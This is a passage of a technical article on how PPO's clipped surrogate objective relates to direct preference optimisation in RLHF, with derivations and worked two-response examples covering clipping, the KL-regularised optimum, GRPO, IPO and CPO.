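# How the clipped PPO objective relates to direct preference optimisation in reinforcement learning from human feedback

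## The two training methods and what it means to compare them

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a language model's responses to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. The method became widely known in 2022, when OpenAI announced that it had used RLHF to train ChatGPT. The usual algorithm for the last stage of RLHF was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement learning method from 2017. PPO has the model write new responses, scores them, and adjusts the model in small steps.

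*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), a much simpler replacement for PPO. DPO needs only a fixed set of comparisons, with no scoring model or newly generated responses. The paper describes it as an algorithm that "implicitly optimizes the same objective as existing RLHF algorithms", but the two methods compute very different formulas. Researchers have since variously held that the methods have the same goal, that their losses belong to one family, and that they are fundamentally different.

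### From comparisons to a training goal

RLHF usually starts from a model that has already been trained on example answers until it follows instructions, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The model writes two responses to a prompt, a labeller picks the better one, and the dataset records the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose training method ChatGPT followed, used roughly 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts with compared responses, and 31,000 prompts for the final reinforcement learning stage (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

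A comparison gives only an order. To turn orders into numbers, most work assumes the Bradley-Terry model, under which every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

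If response A has reward 1 and response B has reward 0, a labeller picks A about 73% of the time. Rewards of 101 and 100 would give the same 73%, so comparisons can't determine the absolute level of a reward. The model also implies that preferences do not form cycles. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that both assumptions fail in practice. Standard PPO-based RLHF and DPO both make them, however, so their failure does not by itself distinguish the two methods.

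The next step in the PPO route is to train a reward model, which is a copy of the language model modified to output a single number, the score $r$. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. This raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's.

The last step would seem to be to make the language model score as highly as possible. Doing only that works badly. The reward model has seen a limited range of text, and a language model that wanders far from that range can find responses that score well and read terribly. RLHF therefore charges a price for wandering:

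$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses. The KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy has moved from a frozen starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to increase reward. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since without it the policy could collapse to a single high-scoring answer. This expression is the KL-regularised goal, which is what they mean by "the same objective".

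### The policy, the old policy and the reference model

Much of the confusion in comparisons of PPO and DPO comes from mixing up three models that have the same architecture and, at the start of training, the same weights.

The policy is the model being trained. The reference model is the frozen model in the KL penalty. It is usually the output of supervised fine-tuning, and in the standard set-up it stays the same for the whole run. The old policy, which is used only in PPO and its relatives, is the policy as it was when it generated the current batch of responses. PPO takes several gradient steps on that batch, then the updated policy becomes the old policy and generates the next batch. *OR ELSE* (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026) makes the same distinction between a reference model for the whole run and an old policy for each batch.

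Suppose that, partway through a run, the reference model gives a certain token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of 0.10, the old policy gives it 0.30 and the current policy gives it 0.33. The token is now 1.1 times as likely as under the old policy and 3.3 times as likely as under the reference model. PPO applies its clipping to the first ratio. DPO has no old policy and uses ratios of the second kind, taken over whole responses. Both ratios have $\pi_\theta$ in the numerator, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, so they can seem more alike than they are if the reader overlooks the subscript in the denominator.

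### The clipped surrogate

PPO needs the old policy because it reuses data. Text is expensive to generate, so one would like to take several gradient steps on each batch, but after the first step the batch no longer comes from the current model. Multiplying each token's contribution by the probability ratio

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

corrects for this. The symbol $a_t$ stands for the token at position $t$ and $s_t$ for everything before it. The ratio then multiplies the advantage $\hat A_t$, an estimate of how much better the token turned out than expected at that point. In PPO the expectation comes from a critic, a further network that learns to predict reward. The trouble is that maximising $\rho_t \hat A_t$ with no restraint favours enormous changes. An earlier algorithm, trust region policy optimisation, capped the KL divergence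 between the old and new policies at each update, which works but needs costly second-order calculations.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the cap with a cheaper device, the clipped surrogate:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

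The clip function leaves the ratio unchanged between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$ and otherwise replaces it with the nearer bound. With the common choice $\epsilon = 0.2$, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. Whether clipping changes the surrogate depends on the sign of the advantage and where the ratio lies. The table gives the surrogate's value for one token at three ratios.

| Advantage | Ratio 0.7 | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.3 |
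|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.7; gradient raises the token's probability | 1.1; gradient raises it | 1.2; gradient is zero |
| −1 | −0.8; gradient is zero | −1.1; gradient lowers it | −1.3; gradient lowers it |

While the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one is between 0.8 and 1.2, PPO behaves like ordinary policy-gradient training, making good tokens more likely and bad tokens less likely. The gradient vanishes only when a good token's ratio rises above 1.2 or a bad token's falls below 0.8. If the ratio leaves the range in the wrong direction, the gradient remains and pushes it back. For example, a good token's ratio can fall to 0.7 because all tokens share the same weights, so a step that helps one can hurt another.

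The minimum in the formula causes that asymmetry. If a bad token's ratio has risen to 1.3, clipping alone would hold its term at −1.2, so the gradient would be zero and the mistake would not be corrected. The minimum instead selects the unclipped value, −1.3, which still has a nonzero gradient. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried the version without the minimum in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* and found that it performed extremely badly.

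Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Training without clipping or a KL penalty averaged −0.39, worse than random. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, compared with 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3. The best of several KL penalties measured against the old policy averaged 0.74. These were small networks controlling simulated bodies, so the margins do not carry over to language models, but the failure of training without either restraint is a more reliable finding.

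On the first gradient step of each batch, the policy and the old policy are the same, so every ratio is exactly 1 and the clip has no effect. Lambert says one to four steps per batch is common. In runs with only one step, the clip acts only through mismatches between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model. When PPO trains a language model, it normally clips each token's ratio separately, so a ten-token response with every ratio at the permitted 1.2 is about 6.2 times as likely as it was under the old policy.

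### One clipped step in a two-response example

A small example shows what the clip does and does not restrain. There is one prompt with two possible responses, A and B, each treated as a single action. The reference model gives A probability 0.2 and B probability 0.8. A has reward 1 and B has reward 0.

Training starts from the reference model, so for the first batch the old policy and the reference model coincide. The expected reward is 0.2. A's advantage is therefore 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and B's is 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. Leave the KL penalty aside for now and write $p$ for the new probability of A. A's ratio is $p/0.2$ and B's is $(1-p)/0.8$. Weighting each response by how often the old policy produces it gives the expected surrogate:

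$$L(p) = 0.2\,\min\!\Big(\tfrac{p}{0.2},\,1.2\Big)(0.8) \;-\; 0.8\,\max\!\Big(\tfrac{1-p}{0.8},\,0.8\Big)(0.2)$$

This form holds for any $p$ of 0.2 or more. At first both terms improve as $p$ grows, and $L$ rises one for one with $p$. At $p = 0.24$, A's ratio reaches 1.2 and A's term stops increasing. B's probability is then 0.76 and its ratio is 0.95, so B's term still improves as B becomes less likely. With only two responses, lowering B's probability raises A's. The surrogate therefore keeps rising with $p$, at a fifth of the earlier slope, until B's ratio reaches 0.8. At that point B's probability is 0.64 and A's is 0.36.

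| Probability of A | A's ratio | B's ratio | Expected surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.24 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.040 |
| 0.36 | 1.8 | 0.80 | 0.064 |
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 0.064 |

At a probability of 0.36, A's ratio is 1.8, well above the clipping limit of 1.2. The surrogate is flat above that limit, so if a large optimiser step or leftover momentum carries A to 0.50, the surrogate has the same value as at 0.36 and provides no gradient to bring A back. The clip removes the incentive to raise the ratio further, but it doesn't bound how far the policy can move.

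Clipping also doesn't limit how far the policy can move over several batches. Suppose each round of training stops where the surrogate goes flat, and the current policy then becomes the old policy for the next round. A's probability goes from 0.20 to 0.36, 0.49, 0.59, 0.71 and 0.85, and in the sixth round it can reach 1. The reference model plays no part in this calculation after the first round, so only the KL penalty can keep a PPO run near it.

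Wang and colleagues proved a general version of what happens between 0.24 and 0.36. If a sample is already past the clip, and the gradient of the whole batch points the way that sample was moving, then a small enough step pushes its ratio further out. In a count over a million samples from reinforcement learning benchmarks, this condition held for 25% to 45% of them, depending on the task. Ratios rose above 4 on almost all tasks, although the nominal limit was 1.2. They also proved that bounding the ratios of sampled actions would not bound the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one. With three or more actions available, the sampled action's ratio can stay in range while the probability of some unsampled action falls towards zero, which makes the divergence grow without limit. This can't happen in the two-response example, because A's probability fixes B's, but it can happen in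 a language model, which chooses among many thousands of tokens.

The clip reduces the incentive to change the policy too much, but it does not limit how far the policy can move, so common descriptions of it are too strong. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) presents it as an approximation to a trust region, and Lambert's textbook explains that with clipping the policy "cannot change too drastically in a single update". *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) gives a rough test for this. Ratios that stay well within 0.5 and 2.0 effectively enforce a trust region, measured by total variation, a distance between distributions. Wang and colleagues measured ratios above 4, which fail that test. The clip is still useful, since it rescued training in the robotics experiments.

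### GRPO and why the clip is still current

PPO in its 2017 form is no longer the default for every large model, but group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, still uses its clipped surrogate. GRPO keeps PPO's probability ratio, clip and minimum but removes the critic. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses, scores them, and sets each response's advantage to its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. If one response in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct one gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. A finding about how the clipped surrogate relates to DPO is therefore relevant to current reasoning models as well as to the chat models of 2022.

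The weakness carries over to GRPO too. Rane and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO and with GRPO, and found that it moved much further from the old policy under GRPO, although both used the same kind of clip. Their groups held only two responses and the runs differed in other respects, so the gap does not show that GRPO drifts more in general. Still, it shows that the presence of a clip is a poor guide to how far a policy will move. Lambert describes two newer variants that change the clip. GSPO clips a single length-adjusted ratio for the whole response, and CISPO clips the weight on each token's gradient so that no token drops out of the update.

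### The DPO loss

DPO starts from the same kind of comparisons and trains the policy on them directly:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad h_\theta(y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with the score replaced by $h_\theta(y)$, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity the implicit reward, and they derive the substitution from the KL-regularised goal. The implicit reward is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if less likely.

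In the two-response example, with a single comparison that A won and $\beta = 1$, both implicit rewards are zero at the reference model and the DPO loss is 0.69. When A's probability reaches 0.36, where the clipped surrogate went flat, the loss is down to 0.37 and still falling. At 0.9 it is 0.03. With only one comparison, the loss keeps falling as A gains probability, though it gradually flattens as the policy ranks the two responses correctly by a wider margin.

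PPO-based RLHF needs a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a critic, and it generates text throughout training. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and a trainer can compute the reference model's probabilities once and store them. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of the same book, lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used DPO or a variant of it.

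### Three meanings of "the same objective"

Two methods can share an objective in the sense that both would reach the same optimal policy given unlimited data, a flexible enough model and perfect optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues make their claim in this sense, about the KL-regularised goal. The clipped surrogate is a different function, which PPO builds for one batch and then discards. In the example, every value of $p$ from 0.36 to 1 maximises it equally well. "PPO's objective" can refer to either the KL-regularised goal or the clipped surrogate, and a statement about one may not hold for the other.

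A stricter meaning is that the two loss functions are equal, perhaps up to a constant or a change of scale, so that they give the same gradients on the same data. The clipped surrogate and the DPO loss are not equal in this way. The clipped surrogate takes single responses with advantages attached and divides by the old policy's probabilities, while the DPO loss takes pairs of responses and divides by the reference model's probabilities. Also, only the clipped surrogate is exactly flat in places. It could still be true that both losses belong to one broader family with features in common, which is a weaker claim.

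Someone training a model mostly cares whether the two methods behave alike in practice, which means that from the same start and with comparable data, they produce similar models and gain similar reward for the same distance from the reference model. A shared optimum does not guarantee this. The functions $(x-3)^2$ and $|x-3|$ both have their minimum at 3, but gradient descent approaches it differently on each and, if stopped early, leaves $x$ in different places. Raheja and Pochhi see a similar gap between PPO and DPO. PPO applies its KL penalty throughout training, to responses the policy has just generated. In DPO, they argue, the KL constraint holds only at the optimal solution, not during training, and the data are fixed in advance. Real training runs stop well short of any optimum, so the two methods can produce noticeably different models even if their optimum is the same.

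## The view that both methods pursue the same goal

The argument for a shared goal begins with the KL-regularised objective, which has an exact solution. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from that solution, and PPO approaches it step by step. If both methods reach it, they produce the same model, even though their formulas differ.

This is still the standard account. *FestDPO* (2026), which adapts DPO to generators that produce their output in a few steps, repeats the derivation and concludes that, under the Bradley-Terry model, the DPO loss and the KL-regularised objective have the same optimal policy.

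### The optimal policy

For one prompt, the KL-regularised goal is the average of $r(x,y) - \beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over the policy's responses. To get the policy that maximises it, take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescale them so that they sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

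The rescaling factor $Z(x)$, called the partition function, depends on the prompt but not on any particular response. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log Z(x) + \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)\,\big/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Putting this expression back into the goal shows why $\pi^*$ is the best policy. The reference model's probabilities cancel, which leaves

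$$\text{goal}(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the unique maximiser.

In the two-response example from the previous section, the reference model gives A probability 0.2 and B probability 0.8, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With $\beta = 1$, A's weight becomes $0.2e \approx 0.544$ and B's stays at 0.8, so $Z$ is about 1.344. The optimal policy therefore gives A probability 0.405 and B probability 0.595, approximately. The goal's value is $\log Z \approx 0.295$ under this policy, compared with 0.2 under the reference model and about −0.61 under a policy that always answers A. The optimal policy still produces the worse response more often, because at this $\beta$ a reward advantage of 1 multiplies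 A's odds by only $e$. With $\beta = 0.1$ it would multiply them by about 22,000, and A's probability would exceed 0.999.

The formula doesn't directly produce a trained model, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, the sum has $10^{500}$ terms.

### From the optimal policy to the DPO loss

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. When one subtracts the expression for one response's reward from the other's, the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ drops out:

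$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(h^*(y_1) - h^*(y_2)\big)$$

Here $h^*(y)$ is the implicit reward of a response under $\pi^*$, the log-ratio term in the expression for $r$. The intractable sum is gone, so the probability of each preference depends only on the optimal policy and the reference model. Since $\pi^*$ is unknown, Rafailov and colleagues replace it with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and choose the weights that make the recorded preferences most likely. The negative log of that likelihood is the DPO loss.

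Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing rewards as log ratios of probabilities does not limit which preferences or optimal policies DPO can represent. Two reward functions that differ by an amount depending only on the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. Each family of such equivalent rewards contains a member of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is the one DPO learns. In the example, the optimal policy's implicit rewards are 0.705 for A and −0.295 for B. Each is 0.295 below the true reward, so the difference between them is still 1. The shared amount also cancels when people rank several responses instead of comparing two.

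Now suppose many labellers compare A and B, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, so that 73.1% prefer A. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) analyses DPO in this setting, with a fixed number of labels for each pair and a random number of wins. Averaged over such labels, the loss is lowest when the policy's predicted preference is also 73.1%, which requires a difference of 1 between the implicit rewards. This happens when A's probability is 0.405, which is also the optimum of the KL-regularised goal. The loss rises from 0.58 at the optimum to 0.99 when A's probability is 0.9, because the 26.9% of labels that prefer B then incur a large loss.

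### The same policy as a resting point of PPO

The standard way to use PPO for RLHF, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, puts the KL penalty inside the reward. PPO then maximises a penalised reward, $r(x,y) - \beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$, which the trainer calculates when the policy generates each response. If the policy that generates the batch is already $\pi^*$, substituting the expression for $r$ in terms of $\pi^*$ makes the log ratios cancel, and every response to $x$ has the same penalised reward, $\beta\log Z(x)$.

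If every response receives the same reward, none is better than expected, so every advantage is zero. The clipped surrogate multiplies ratios by advantages, so both it and its gradient are zero for any new policy and any value of $\epsilon$. This also holds token by token if the critic is exact and rewards are not discounted, because after any partial response, all continuations lead to the same total reward, so no token is better than another.

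The example shows how the advantages change sign around the optimum.

| Probability of A | A's penalised reward | B's penalised reward | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.000 | +0.800 |
| 0.360 | 0.412 | 0.223 | +0.121 |
| 0.405 | 0.295 | 0.295 | 0 |
| 0.500 | 0.084 | 0.470 | −0.193 |

PPO makes A more likely below 0.405 and less likely above it. Among policies that give every response some probability, $\pi^*$ is the only one whose advantages are all zero. The first gradient step on each batch, when every ratio is 1, is also a gradient ascent step on the KL-regularised objective. So when the reward includes the KL penalty, the clipped surrogate leads towards the optimum of that objective.

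However, the policy may not settle at its resting point unless its steps are small enough. Suppose training on each batch continues until the surrogate goes flat, as in the earlier calculation without a KL penalty. With the penalty and $\epsilon = 0.2$, A's probability goes from 0.20 to 0.36, 0.49, 0.39 and 0.51. The policy turns back after passing 0.405 but keeps overshooting, because the distance it moves on each batch depends on $\epsilon$ and hardly at all on the size of the advantages.

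The critic can also cause trouble, because at the optimum it has to predict $\beta\log Z(x)$, which DPO cancels. Rafailov and colleagues argue that this baseline can be difficult to learn, and that leaving it out could make the gradient very noisy, although it would not change the optimal policy. On their account, DPO and PPO pursue the same goal, but DPO makes it easier to reach.

### What the agreement depends on

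The derivation assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove that DPO and RLHF with a fitted reward model have the same optimal policy even when this assumption is false, as long as the reward model's loss has a minimum at finite rewards. For example, suppose three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next 73% of the time. No set of rewards can reproduce these preferences. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives the responses equal rewards, and both methods ignore the cycle and leave the policy at the reference model. Bradley-Terry is necessary for the stronger claim that the shared policy is optimal for the reward that actually produced the labels.

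The policy class must also be rich enough to contain $\pi^*$. Otherwise, the two methods can produce different policies. For example, suppose a model cannot distinguish two equally common prompts, so it must give response A the same probability on both. A's reward advantage is 1 on the first prompt and 3 on the second, the reference model gives A a probability of 0.2 on each, and $\beta$ is 1. The KL-regularised goal averages the rewards, which gives A a probability of 0.65. DPO averages the preference probabilities, 73.1% and 95.3%, which gives 0.57. The results differ even with unlimited labels and perfect optimisation. Large language models are flexible, but they share weights across millions of prompts, so similar conflicts can occur in practice.

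Coverage matters because comparisons constrain only the responses that appear in them. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of three responses that the reference model considers equally likely, where the data compare only the first two. The data fix the ratio between the probabilities of those two responses but leave the third's probability undetermined. They derived this for their own alternative loss, but it also holds for DPO. If a reward model is trained on the same data, the third response's score is likewise undetermined. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) attributes the problem to an oversimplified regulariser in a reformulation of DPO. Its analysis requires the sampling distribution to give every response a non-zero probability, and its complete regulariser covers so many responses that the paper has to approximate it. Raheja and Pochhi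 report a theorem that DPO needs data covering whatever any policy might produce, while online methods need to cover only what the optimal policy produces.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that RLHF and DPO have the same set of optima regardless of coverage or the number of labels. The proof assumes that the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions, that the optimal policies lie within the policy class and that optimisation is exact. This is compatible with the previous result because poor coverage leaves many policies tied for best. The two methods can still reach different policies in that set, and which one a run reaches depends on how its network generalises.

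Exact optimisation is the least realistic of these conditions. In Rafailov and colleagues' own sentiment experiment, DPO gained more reward than PPO at the same divergence, which could not have happened if both methods had exactly optimised the same goal.

Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* that DPO's target is not $\pi^*$, the optimum the two methods are said to share. They construct an online counterpart of DPO that compares pairs freshly drawn from the current policy, and show that its optimum is $\pi^*$. The DPO loss differs from this online loss by two terms. The first vanishes only when the current policy matches the one that supplied the data, and the second reflects how unpredictable the preferences are under the current policy.

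That conclusion doesn't follow, because the same policy can minimise different losses. For any single pair, the average DPO loss is lowest when the policy predicts the true preference probability, and $\pi^*$ does so for every pair. Changing how often each pair appears therefore changes the loss, but $\pi^*$ still minimises it, provided that the data cover the responses. The source of the pairs matters when the model can't fit them all or when training stops early. The difference that Su and colleagues identified may therefore affect real training runs, but it doesn't refute the result for the ideal case.

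### A proposed condition on the reference model

A more recent challenge concerns the reference model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, present a theorem that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if every pair in the dataset satisfies

$$\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x) \;>\; -\,\frac{r^*(x,y_w) - r^*(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

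where $r^*$ is the true reward. The left side is negative if the reference model considers the preferred response less likely than the rejected one. The condition requires the reward difference, divided by $\beta$, to be large enough to overcome that bias. In other words, the optimal policy $\pi^*$ has to give the preferred response the higher probability. When it doesn't, they argue, RLHF accepts the reversed ranking as a fair trade for staying near the reference model, while DPO keeps pushing the preferred response up relative to the reference model.

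The two-response example violates the condition, since the left side is $\log(0.2/0.8) \approx -1.386$ and the right side is −1. The optimal policy therefore gives B the higher probability. DPO ends up at exactly 0.405, which it should not do if the theorem held for Bradley-Terry labels.

The explanation lies in how the proof counts labels. Yang and colleagues assume that the preferred response always has the higher true reward, and the part of the proof that derives disagreement counts the pair only in that order. Starting from $\pi^*$, they make the preferred response slightly more likely and observe that the DPO loss falls. It does fall if every label favours that response, because there are no opposite labels to raise the loss. But the same step also lowers the loss when the condition holds. The part that derives agreement relies on $\pi^*$ matching the true preference probabilities,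 which requires labels in both orders.

A second reference model separates the two explanations. Suppose it gives A and B probability 0.5 each, which satisfies the condition.

| Reference probability of A | Condition | Optimum with the true reward | DPO, 73.1% of labels for A | DPO, one label, for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | violated | 0.405 | 0.405 | tends to 1 |
| 0.5 | satisfied | 0.731 | 0.731 | tends to 1 |

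In both rows, DPO matches the KL-regularised goal when the labels are random and differs from it when there is a single label. The condition on the reference model doesn't affect this, but it correctly indicates whether the KL-regularised optimum ranks the two responses as people do. An objection to a policy that still prefers B is an objection to the shared goal, or to the choice of $\beta$, and so applies to PPO as much as to DPO.

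Yang and colleagues checked their condition on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with $\beta = 0.1$ and found that 45.5% of preference pairs violated it. The reward term averaged only 0.20, while the reference model's log ratio had a standard deviation of 46.69. Much of that spread probably comes from differences in response length. Each extra token lowers the probability of the whole response, so a good answer that runs fifty tokens longer than a bad one will usually have a lower probability. A violation can therefore reflect the lengths of the two answers rather than a tendency of the model to produce bad ones.

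They also identify a practical problem that the objection to the theorem does not affect. DPO weights each pair by $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is how far the log ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's has risen above its value under the reference model. The weight begins at 0.5. If the log ratio starts at −46.7 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the weight has fallen to about 0.009 by the time the policy assigns the two responses equal probability. Training on that pair has almost stopped before the policy ranks it correctly, and a run of ordinary length may never reach that point.

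Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a reward for ranking the recorded pairs correctly, with strength $\gamma$, to the KL-regularised goal. In the loss this becomes a margin that the DPO difference must exceed:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l) - \gamma\Big[\tfrac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} + \tfrac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big]\Big)$$

In the exact derivation, the margin depends on the optimal policy's probabilities. CPO uses the reference model's probabilities instead, so that the margin stays fixed during training. Setting $\gamma = 0$ recovers DPO. By the paper's formula for the smallest sufficient $\gamma$, a value of about 0.062 would raise A's probability to 0.5 in the two-response example. At that probability, the original KL-regularised goal has a value of 0.277, compared with 0.295 at its optimum, so CPO corrects the ranking by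 changing the goal.

In their main experiment, CPO's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts, was 32.6%, compared with 28.9% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark, its length-controlled win rate was 26.6%, compared with 25.1% for DPO. The gap was much wider when they deliberately made the reference model worse by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran each method on the rest. DPO's length-controlled win rates fell to between 15% and 17%, while CPO's stayed between 24% and 28%. This is good evidence that a margin helps when the reference model is poor, but none of these comparisons includes a PPO run, so they are not evidence that DPO and RLHF have different optima.

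### Unanimous labels and the fitted reward model

The last column of the table does describe a real problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had already diagnosed it, using an objective that covers both methods:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p^*(y \text{ preferred to } y')\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $p^*$ is the true preference probability, $\mu$ is the distribution that rival responses are sampled from, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. If $\Psi$ is the log odds, $\Psi(q) = \log(q/(1-q))$, this becomes the KL-regularised goal, because under the Bradley-Terry model the log odds of a preference equal the difference in reward. Raheja and Pochhi depart from the original definition and use the name ΨPO for a family of losses in which $\Psi$ acts on the difference between implicit rewards.

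The log odds grow without limit as a preference approaches certainty. Raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% increases them by as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. At 100% the implied reward difference is infinite. The KL penalty then has no effect on the final policy, which gives the losing response zero probability however large $\beta$ is.

People rarely agree completely on matters of taste, but a small sample of labels can easily be unanimous, and a single label always is. If 73.1% of people prefer A, three labels will all favour A about 39% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained DPO on three responses with one label for each pair, where the labels formed a consistent ranking. After 18,000 steps, the policy put nearly all its probability on the top response at every $\beta$ they tried. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), sets $\Psi(q) = q$, which cannot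 exceed 1. On a single label, IPO moves the log ratio of preferred to rejected towards a fixed target, $1/(2\beta)$ above its reference value. In the two-response example with one label for A, IPO leaves A's probability at 0.29, while DPO pushes it towards 1. However, IPO is not a safer way to reach the KL-regularised optimum, because with unlimited random labels it would leave A at 0.24 instead of 0.405.

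PPO may or may not avoid the problem, depending on where its reward comes from. The comparison in the table was unequal because it gave RLHF the true reward and DPO a single label. A reward model fitted to the same label has the same problem, because its loss keeps falling as the difference between A's score and B's grows. With unlimited training, the difference would become infinite, and a policy optimised against that reward model would also give A probability 1. This is the limiting case of the equivalence that Swamy and colleagues prove for finite data.

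In practice, reward models learn finite reward differences. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that regularisation leaves these models underfitted, which is crucial to keeping the final policy near the reference model. If the fitted reward difference is 3, for instance, the KL-regularised optimum gives A a probability of 0.83. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, so it lacks this protection, though early stopping can restore some of it. A DPO run stopped when its implicit rewards differ by 3 also gives A a probability of 0.83. However, DPO has to be stopped before it reaches its own optimum, which is a bad policy, whereas PPO can be trained to its optimum with a finite reward and stay there.

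Having one label per pair is also less damaging than the toy cases suggest, because networks generalise across similar pairs. Suppose the model treats 1,000 very similar prompts as one, and 731 of their 1,000 labels favour A. The 269 labels for B then limit the preference for A just as repeated labels on a single prompt would, and DPO's optimum is again 0.405. A large model may behave much like this early in training. With more passes over the data, it can learn to distinguish the prompts and fit each label separately, which moves the optimum towards certainty.

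Pooling does not help when the labels really are certain. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) makes this point about mathematics, where each pair consists of a correct and an incorrect solution. DPO's optimum gives the incorrect solution zero probability whatever $\beta$ is, and since the two solutions often share many tokens, pushing one down so hard can damage the model's overall performance. PPO can avoid the infinite reward here by scoring correct answers 1 and incorrect answers 0, without a Bradley-Terry fit. If A is correct and B is not, PPO's optimum at $\beta = 1$ again gives A a probability of 0.405, while DPO's gives it a probability of 1. In this setting the two methods have different targets even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

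## The view that both are utility-based losses

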